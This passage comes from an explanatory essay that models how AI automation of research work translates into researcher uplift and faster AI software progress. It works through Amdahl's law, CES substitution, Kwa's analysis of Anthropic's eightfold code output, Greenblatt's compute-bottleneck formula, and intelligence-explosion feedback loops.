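| Old week | 12 of 40 hours | 30% |
| New week | 32 of 72 hours | 44% |

AI has not taken over any more of the old work, but the share has risen by almost half. The new tools may be worth much less than 20 hours of a researcher's time, since nobody thought them worth building before. Davidson's fixed weights from 2020 avoid this inflation, but they describe the work less accurately as jobs change. Jones and Tonetti keep their list of tasks fixed by treating new methods as better ways to do old tasks, just as a tractor and an ox both till the soil. This works well for farming, but reviewing an AI agent's logs is harder to match to an old task.

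### Why one score is not enough

Even the simplest logistic curve has two unknowns, E_half and v. A benchmark score can help fix at most one point on the curve, and only after someone has converted the score into a share of work automated. Jurkovic first converted a score of 90% into at least 40% of work, and later into about 15%. The table shows how long it would take to get from each share to 99% automation if effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year.

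| Share automated when models score 90% | Years to 99% on the fast curve | Years to 99% on the slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 8.2 |

Changing the share from 15% to 40% brings the date forward by one to two years, while changing the slope moves it by five to seven. The score contains no information about the slope, and earlier scores on the same benchmark don't help much because they don't show how much harder the other research tasks are.

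A forecaster therefore needs at least one more measurement of the share automated, at a different level of capability. METR's note suggests repeating studies of how much AI speeds people up, counting the tasks AI takes over each year, or giving older models the work people now give to newer ones. Suppose today's model can do 12 hours of the invented week, and an older one with a tenth of the effective compute could do eight. The shares would be 30% and 20%, giving a 1/v of about 4.3, just beyond the slow end of Kwa's range. If the older model could do only six hours, 1/v would be about 2.6. That two-hour difference in one measurement would reduce the forecast time between 50% and 99% automation from nearly eight years to less than five.

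## From the share automated to faster researchers

A forecaster who knows that AI can do 30% of a researcher's old work still has to estimate how much more the researcher gets done. The simplest estimate is 1/(1 − *f*), which gives a speed-up of 1.43 for the invented week with 12 automated hours. This formula is a form of Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run step by step limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole program.

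### Amdahl's law

Take a job that used to need one unit of a person's time. AI makes a share *f* of it *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The new time is *f*/*s* + (1 − *f*), and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / (f/s + 1 − f)

If AI's part needs no human time, *s* is infinite, *f*/*s* is zero and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − *f*). In practice, someone has to instruct the AI and check its work. If that takes six minutes for every hour of work that AI takes over, *s* is 10.

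| Share taken over by AI | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 | No human time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08× | 1.16× | 1.18× |
| 40% | 1.25× | 1.56× | 1.67× |
| 80% | 1.67× | 3.57× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.90× | 6.90× | 20× |

Six minutes of checking per hour of work that AI takes over hardly matters when AI does 15% of the work, but at 95% it cuts the speed-up by about two thirds. Engineers at Anthropic have already run into this limit. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), human code review has become a new bottleneck because the company now produces so much more code.

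### Testing Jurkovic's figures

Jurkovic's forecasts of software progress, 1.25 and 2.5 times as fast, exceed the speed-ups of 1.18 and 1.67 that Amdahl's law allows for his shares of 15% and 40%. The gap would close if AI also helped people enough with the work they still do themselves. If it makes them *r* times as fast at that work, the whole speed-up becomes *r*/(1 − *f*), so

r = speed-up × (1 − f)

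For the December 2024 forecast, *r* is 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.06. AI would have to make researchers 6% faster at the remaining tasks, which it might do by finding papers and explaining error messages. For the spring 2024 forecast, *r* is 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. A 50% gain on tasks that AI cannot do alone is a substantial claim, and a SWE-bench score provides no evidence for it. Time spent waiting for computing power would raise both requirements.

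### Work that was not worth doing before

The gap can also close because people do more of whatever has become cheap, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks compares how long the old mix of work takes with and without AI, as Amdahl's law does. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the mix that people choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is the factor by which the worth of their work rises. Under some simplifying assumptions,

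uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The same work now takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 40/22.5 = 1.78. If the researcher instead keeps coding for 20 hours a week, they produce eight times as much code. Without AI, that code would have taken 160 hours and the full week's work would have taken 180, so the uplift on new tasks is 180/40 = 4.5.

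The true gain in value is at least 1.78, because the researcher could have kept the old mix of tasks and done 1.78 times as much of each. It is at most 4.5, because someone with 180 hours and no AI could have produced the same work, but would probably have preferred to write less code and do more of the other tasks.

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, asks whether it matters if we measure the share of time someone spends on tasks that AI speeds up before or after they started using AI. It matters a great deal in the example, where coding takes half the week in both periods. An eightfold speedup in coding gives an overall speedup of 1.78 if we treat the 50% as the old share and 4.5 if we treat it as the new one.

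A case from Anthropic shows how large the difference can get. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. This is an uplift on new tasks, since Anthropic says the fixes would not otherwise have been made. They were therefore presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work where the time saved greatly exceeds the value gained.

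None of this matters much when the speed-up is small. Hulten's theorem, an economics result that Cunningham and Whitfill also discuss, implies that the effect of a small improvement depends only on the share of time spent on the improved task. If AI made the researcher's coding just 10% faster, the uplift would be 4.8% on old tasks and 5% on new tasks.

### Complements and substitutes

Where the gain in value falls between the two limits depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like left and right shoes, and substitutes if one can stand in for the other, like butter and margarine.

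In research, coding can complement other work or substitute for it. If every experiment needs one script and one careful reading of the results, a second script is useless until someone has time to read more results. But a researcher who can't tell which of 100 settings will work best might write a program that tries them all instead of thinking further about which to choose.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers the whole range with one adjustable number:

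Y = [β × c^ρ + (1 − β) × n^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the value of the research, c is the amount of code and n is the amount of other work, each measured as a multiple of its level before AI. β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the time needed for a piece of code falls by 1%, people use about σ% more code relative to other work.

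Now let AI make coding *g* times as fast and leave other work unchanged. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, their uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0, in which researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. The formula then becomes 1/(β/g + 1 − β), with β in the role of *f* and *g* in the role of *s*. At σ = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches

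U = g^β

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use as a default. With this function, the share of time spent on coding stays the same however fast coding becomes. The table applies the general formula to the researcher who spent half the week coding.

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8× as fast | Uplift if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.78× | 2× |
| 0.25 | 1.95× | 2.5× |
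| 0.5 | 2.18× | 4× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.50× | no limit |

Below σ = 1, other work always sets a limit, but the limit rises quickly as substitution gets easier. If the automated tasks take no time and AI gives no help with the rest, the formula reduces to (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)). This matches Jurkovic's 1.25-fold speed-up from 15% automation when σ is about 0.27, and his 2.5-fold speed-up from 40% when σ is about 0.44. Neither value is extreme, so his figures are consistent if plentiful AI work can replace some human work and computing power doesn't hold up progress. Anyone who thinks research tasks come in fixed proportions would have to reject both pairs of figures.

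### More workers or faster workers

An uplift of 2 can mean that AI helps as much as doubling the number of researchers, or as much as having the same researchers work twice as fast. Forecasters call the first parallel uplift and the second serial uplift. A serial uplift speeds up research more than a parallel uplift of the same size, because some steps have to wait for others. An essay from Epoch AI gives the example of a robot factory, where engineers have to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over. Hiring more engineers does not remove the time these rounds take, but better tools might, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once.

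The forecasting model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) converts one kind of uplift into the other by taking a square root:

serial coding uplift = √(parallel coding uplift)

Under this rule, having four times as many programmers has the same effect as making the existing ones twice as fast, and having a hundred times as many has the same effect as making them ten times as fast. In early 2026, the model's median setting was that AI gave leading companies the equivalent of 1.8 times as many software engineers, which corresponds to the same engineers working 1.34 times as fast. The square root is a judgement about how badly large teams divide up their work, and AI agents might coordinate better or worse than people do. Forecasters often use "coding uplift" for either quantity, so comparing their estimates requires checking which one each forecaster means.

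### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the research

In July 2026 Kwa applied these formulas to a figure from Anthropic, which had reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline period. Anthropic describes that period variously as 2024 and as 2021–2025. Kwa uses 2021–2024, when code per engineer stayed flat. The figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it may not hold for the median engineer.

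Kwa's simplest calculation of the serial researcher uplift has four steps:

1. Code output has risen by a factor M = 8, and each new line is worth as much as an old one.
2. Before AI, researchers spent half their time coding, so β = 0.5. This is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable.
3. AI does not speed up anything except coding. Under Cobb-Douglas researchers also keep dividing their time as before, so the amount of other work stays the same.
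4. The uplift is therefore U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

The second step has a large effect on the result. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β but keeps it at 0.5 throughout. Other values give quite different answers:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift from 8× code |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87× |
| 40% | 2.30× |
| 50% | 2.83× |
| 60% | 3.48× |

In the invented week, the five automated tasks, all loosely connected with coding, took 30% of the time. If we add the hours spent on failed training runs, the share is 45% and the uplift is 2.55. The uplift falls below 2 for anyone who spent less than a third of their time coding.

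### Why substitutability hardly matters here

The CES table above showed uplifts from 1.78 to 4.5 for the same coding speed, so one might expect Kwa's result to depend heavily on σ. It doesn't, because he starts from how much code people produce and not from how fast they produce it. The amount of code reflects both their speed and the time they choose to spend on coding:

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

With M fixed at 8, a different σ implies a different coding speed, and the two changes largely cancel in the uplift.

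| σ | Implied coding speed | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If code and other work are complements, researchers move many hours from coding to other work as AI speeds up coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding more than eight times as fast. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of their week coding, and part of the eightfold rise comes from the extra hours. AI has then made coding less than eight times as fast, but the code is a better replacement for other work.

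The cancellation is this close only by luck. For σ near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4, and is only 0.08 at M = 8. If code output rose twentyfold, the same method would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so later figures from Anthropic may be harder to interpret.

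If the new code is as useful as the old, the eightfold rise also rules out the strict form of Amdahl's law, in which researchers need code in fixed proportion to their other work. Even if coding took no time and researchers spent the whole week on other work, they would get only twice as much of it done, so they would want only twice as much code. Kwa thinks that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of people's time at Anthropic, which implies a σ of at least 0.5.

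Evidence from ordinary software development suggests a lower value. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. After adopting agents that edit code alongside them, developers wrote 741% more lines but opened only 65% more pull requests and published only 20% more releases (finished versions of a program). The economists estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

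If the elasticity σ were 0.25 at Anthropic too, Kwa's equations would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take up 1.5% of researchers' time. The uplift would still be about 2.5, but the other two numbers would be implausible. A sceptic could just as well conclude that σ is low and that many of the new lines of code are worth little.

The comparison is limited because Demirer and colleagues measure an elasticity between successive stages of making software, while Kwa's σ relates code to everything else a researcher does. Their data also leave out most internal company software, and an AI company can benefit from an experiment without releasing anything. Still, applied to their 8.4-fold increase in lines of code, Kwa's simplest formula would give an uplift of 2.9, far above the 1.2-fold increase in releases.

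### Two kinds of code

Kwa's own correction divides code into low-stakes code, such as a quick script for a chart, and high-stakes code, such as the program that controls a large training run. He assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more. In his formula, the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code is sped up by a factor of 27, high-stakes code is sped up by a factor of 3. The two kinds of code are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and code as a whole still combines with other work through a Cobb-Douglas function.

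| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up, low-stakes | Speed-up, high-stakes | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4× | 2.1× | 2.33× |
| 70% | 13.8× | 2.4× | 2.39× |
| 50% | 22.6× | 2.8× | 2.49× |
| 30% | 44.9× | 3.6× | 2.66× |

In the 50% row, researchers now spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, but that code makes up roughly three quarters of the lines they write. They write nearly 12 times as much low-stakes code as before and only about four times as much high-stakes code. Because the two kinds are complements, the value of all the code rises about 6.2-fold instead of eightfold, and the square root of 6.2 is 2.49.

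Kwa rejects shares below 30% or above 90%. A smaller share would require a speed-up of more than 45 times on low-stakes code, and a larger one would mean researchers spent almost no coding time on reviews or big experiments. Within the range, the uplift is about 2.3 to 2.7. This version is more sensitive to its elasticity than the simple version is. Varying the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 changes the result by 11% either way at a share of 90%, and by 17% at a share of 30%.

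### How much the objections could take away

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If coding used to take half of working time, the simple formula gives an uplift below 2 only if correcting for all the objections reduces the eightfold rise in code to less than fourfold.

AI may need more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines on issues where they could use AI as on issues where they couldn't (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls this estimate "sketchy", but adjusting for it would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. His two-kinds version then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

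He doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of about two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and in his experience the newer models are not much wordier. But he notes that people who work very fast may stop reading the code, which could let it grow even longer.

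Some of the new code may do new things that are barely useful. At METR, people have had AI diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one quick check. Kwa considers the possibility that AI speeds up writing such code more than 20-fold and that the code is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. If half of Anthropic's merged lines were worth a tenth as much as the rest, the eightfold rise would amount to a 4.4-fold one, and the simple formula would give 2.1.

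Such code must have some value if people choose their work sensibly, because an hour spent writing it with AI must then be worth at least as much as an hour of their core coding. Most of Kwa's colleagues write it less than 25 times as fast with AI, so that hour replaces at most 25 hours of writing by hand. Each of those hours must then be worth at least 4% of an hour of core coding.

But researchers may program with AI more than their projects need, because it can be fun. Kwa doesn't estimate the size of this effect but expects it to grow as AI gets faster. If a quarter of the new code were written only for enjoyment, the rise in useful code would be sixfold and the uplift 2.45. METR found that developers can believe they are faster when they are slower, so researchers might not notice, although the people at Anthropic have far more practice with AI.

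| Assumption | Equivalent rise in code | Uplift by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| All lines are equally useful | 8× | 2.83× |
| AI code is 1.22 times as long | 6.6× | 2.56× |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4× | 2.09× |
| AI code is 2.57 times as long | 3.1× | 1.76× |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half has very little value | about 2.5× | 1.58× |

The last row comes from Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note. He agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. He also worries that the figure includes staff who do no research. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past year, and if AI has mainly sped up the non-researchers, the gain for research is smaller. Kwa thinks the head count is unlikely to distort the result much. Kwa states at the start of the note that the assumptions and conclusion are his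 own and that others at METR disagree. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

The calculation also leaves out any speedup from AI on work other than coding. If AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at that work, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. This does not contradict Kwa's estimate, because that pace also depends on computing power.

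Other forecasters' estimates are lower. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed in an exchange on Redwood Research's blog that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code. AI Futures Project's August 2026 update cites his private estimate of a 1.7 uplift for all AI research labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, puts the uplift for coding alone at 2. If that means programmers work twice as fast, and they used to spend half their time coding, Cobb-Douglas gives a researcher uplift of 1.41.

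Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement with data it already has or could easily collect. Knowing what share of their time researchers now spend on coding would help narrow down σ and the coding speed. To measure wordiness, the company could have a model delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If the model could delete a much larger share of the AI code than of the human code, Kwa's estimate would have to come down.

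## From faster researchers to faster software progress

Doubling the speed of researchers less than doubles the pace of software progress, because experiments need scarce computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Part of the gain also wears off over time, because people tend to solve the easy problems first and the remaining ones are harder.

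### Greenblatt's rule

In April 2026 Greenblatt proposed a rough formula for the effect of scarce computing power, in an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

R&D speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the serial researcher uplift, and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt reasons that a company whose staff work *X* times as fast, with *X* times the computing power, would progress *X* times as fast. If computing power stays the same, only the labour term affects the result.

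Kwa applies the formula to his simplest estimate for Anthropic, a researcher uplift of 2.83, which gives an R&D speed-up of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. By the same formula, doubling the pace of R&D requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

AI improves through R&D, which here means better algorithms and methods, and because companies train larger models. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to R&D and one third to larger models. Faster researchers speed up only the R&D share, so a fourfold uplift makes R&D about 2.15 times as fast but AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, R&D must be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3.

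Other estimates of the required uplift are higher. Greenblatt says AI Futures Project's model requires about 8. Anthropic's estimate is roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or about 40 if its staff's reports of a fourfold gain are right. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs, an uplift of 8 implies a labour exponent of about 0.44, and an uplift of 40 implies about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts Anthropic's figure, unless the staff were reporting something looser than a speed-up of their whole job.

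Company budgets offer a rough check on the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its money sensibly, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest pays for computing power, the exponents are about 1/3 for the number of researchers and 2/3 for computing power. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, researchers' speed counts twice as much as their number, so speed and computing power get equal weight, or 0.5 each. This is close to Greenblatt's guess, although the cost of training models is not a company's whole research budget.

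### What Jurkovic's forecasts now require

Jurkovic's two forecasts are for software progress 1.25 times as fast and at least 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives the researcher uplift needed for each, and Amdahl's law converts that uplift into a share of work automated. The table also includes the alternative exponents that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible.

| Labour exponent | R&D speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Needed for 1.25× progress | Needed for 2.5× progress |
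|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37× | 2.1× uplift, 52% automated | 21× uplift, 95% automated |
| 0.55 | 1.77× | 1.5× uplift, 33% automated | 5.3× uplift, 81% automated |
| 0.7 | 2.07× | 1.4× uplift, 27% automated | 3.7× uplift, 73% automated |

With the central exponent, AI must do a third of the work to make progress 25% faster, but Jurkovic expected it to do about 15%. To make progress 2.5 times as fast, AI must do about 80% of the work, twice his minimum of 40%. Automating 15% of the work would make progress 9% faster, and automating 40% would make it 32% faster.

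These results depend on the strict assumptions of Amdahl's law. The required shares would be lower if AI also helped with the remaining work or could replace some of it. The calculation leaves out growth in computing power because Jurkovic compared future progress with a pace that already included such growth.

Another assumption is that automation makes researchers faster. If it acts more like hiring extra staff, the square-root rule applies, and the required uplifts rise from 1.5 to 2.25 and from 5.3 to 28. AI would then have to do 56% of the work for the smaller gain and 96% for the larger one.

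### How tightly computing power binds

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so faster researchers can always make up for a lack of computing power, though with diminishing returns. People who expect a tighter limit on this substitution prefer the general CES function, with labour and computing power as inputs and an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. The table keeps Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45 as the weights and shows the R&D speed-up for a fixed amount of computing power.

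| σ | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 30 | Infinitely fast researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55× | 2.1× | 2.2× |
| 0.87 | 1.74× | 5.2× | about 200× |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 1.77× | 6.5× | no limit |

The middle value is the median setting in the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. At an uplift of 2.83, the three versions differ by less than the uncertainty in the uplift, so measurements at today's AI companies will hardly help tell them apart. The versions differ greatly once AI does nearly all of the work. At σ = 0.5, software progress could never go 2.5 times as fast without more computing power, no matter how much research AI automated. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold.

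Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of staff and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When computing power gets cheaper, a company that can easily use it in place of staff will spend a larger share of its budget on it, while a company that needs more staff to make use of it will spend a smaller share. The two inputs are substitutes in their basic version, but complements in a second version that accounts for the growing size of the leading models.

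The two versions ultimately disagree about what researchers can learn from small experiments. If an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, useful experiments must grow along with the models, and a fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer of them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that the limited data available rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the models. They also note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and that more research might improve these methods, and they consider the question open.

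Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. The efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, rose about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern is unavoidable, new algorithms will bring smaller and smaller gains once training runs stop growing. But companies may have found such algorithms simply because they were planning larger runs and looked for methods that suited them.

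Those who put more weight on labour often appeal to a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe an imaginary company with the same total computing power as today's leading ones, but with fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

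The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second doesn't necessarily follow. With σ = 0.5, making researchers ten times slower cuts progress to a sixth of its old pace, while making them ten times faster only doubles it. A shortage of labour can severely limit progress even if extra labour adds little beyond a certain point. The argument is still evidence against the view that labour hardly matters today.

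Researchers at the companies also disagree about whether computing power will limit progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

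Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. A large training run can take three months or more, and researchers can't study the result until it finishes. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

### Ideas get harder to find

Greenblatt's formula gives the speed-up at the moment when AI starts to help. To work out what happens later, forecasters need an assumption about how much harder research gets as software improves. Kwa's February model uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth:

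S' = R × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, S' is the rate at which it rises, and R is research input, which combines labour and computing power. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

S'/S = R / S^β

If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and the same research input produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, research input has to double each time software efficiency doubles, or the growth rate falls. Kwa assumes a value between 0.3 and 1. At 0.3, research input has to rise by 23% with each doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate steady.

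Suppose research input has been growing just fast enough for software efficiency to triple every year. AI then doubles research input once, and the input keeps growing at its old rate from the new level.

| β | Pace at first | After one year | After two years | Eventual lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 2× | 2× | grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 2× | 1.56× | 1.35× | 25 months |
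| 0.5 | 2× | 1.41× | 1.20× | 15 months |
| 1 | 2× | 1.20× | 1.06× | 8 months |

For any β above zero, the pace gradually returns to normal. Software stays ahead of where it would have been without the speedup, but the lead stops growing. A forecast of "2.5 times faster progress" is therefore incomplete without a time period. Progress would stay that fast for several years only if AI kept becoming more useful.

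The same correction applies to a calculation by Kwa. He points out that computing power is tripling every year, which raises research input about 1.6-fold under Greenblatt's exponents. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, the formula would have R&D going 5.1 times as fast as today. But if software efficiency started out tripling every year, it would have grown at least ninefold by then. With β = 0.5, that would make ideas at least three times as hard to find, so R&D would go at most 1.7 times as fast as today.

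### When better software speeds up research

In a feedback loop where each 1% gain in software efficiency (S) raises research input by *k*%, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(k − β). Progress therefore speeds up if *k* is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. If β is 0.5, then after ten doublings of S, progress is almost six times slower than at the start with *k* at 0.25, and almost six times faster with *k* at 0.75.

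In Kwa's model the loop is always too weak to sustain itself. Once AI does most of the work, the labour it frees grows roughly as S^v, where v is his automation velocity, and labour enters research input with an exponent α, so *k* equals α times v. The highest values in his ranges are 0.35 and 0.67, which give a *k* of 0.23, less than his lowest β of 0.3. Progress can therefore speed up only while companies keep adding people or computing power. Both inputs grow fast enough that, even with β at 0.9, the model has AI doing 99% of AI research by about 2034.

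The loop can be much stronger if AI does all of the work. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and no human tasks remain to slow them down. Economists describe this case using the returns to research effort, or *r*, which corresponds to *k*/β. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks.

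That last condition excludes most of the dispute over computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a more detailed model of automation, in which better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. This model, too, leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, and the paper calls this omission an important restriction.

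### Is the loop strong enough now?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop with current AI. They looked for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

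The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the economists set the return at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a β of about 1, the top of Kwa's range.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time the computing power used to train them grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). The economists assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more computing power, so they use 6.5 for the third quantity. The second quantity then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

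To compare this with experience, they used the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over 16 points, this comes to 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point, well below 15%. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

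The 15% threshold is sensitive to the return to research. The 1.2 and 1.9 in the table are the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. The last row uses a higher estimate of software progress, tenfold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues list but do not use.

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency triples every year | 1 | 15% |
| Low estimate of *r* | 1.2 | 13% |
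| High estimate of *r* | 1.9 | 8% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold every year | 2.1 | 7% |

With either of the last two assumptions, a gain of 9% would be enough. But using 9% assumes that all research effort gains as much as engineers do. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift for engineers becomes a 2.14-fold gain in R&D, or about 5% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the loop has still been too weak on average over the whole period.

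It is less safe for the most recent models, because the average doesn't show whether the gain per point changed. If the uplift had reached 2 after the first 12 points and doubled over the last four, each of those four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They say the data needed to track it, such as how AI companies divide their research spending, are mostly not public.

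Their threshold is also stricter than Jurkovic's forecasts require. If companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people, progress can be 25% faster, or 2.5 times as fast, even if AI could not sustain the acceleration alone. The calculation leaves out the effect of AI revenue on these purchases, a feedback loop that the economists expect to be slower.

An acceleration could also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, especially where results are easy to check. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI reduces one process's share to almost nothing. The run would then need about half as much computing power as before, and further progress would depend on the other process.

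### Asking forecasters directly

Because so many inputs are uncertain, some researchers ask people for probabilities instead of using equations. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had earned the title by predicting accurately on other subjects.

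The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. The participants also gave probabilities assuming that AI had reached certain levels of research ability by 2027.

| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
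| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects of a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption about month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts', nearly closing the gap between the groups. The experts may already have expected such AI, or they may have thought that other obstacles would matter more, but the medians can't show which. Assuming a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

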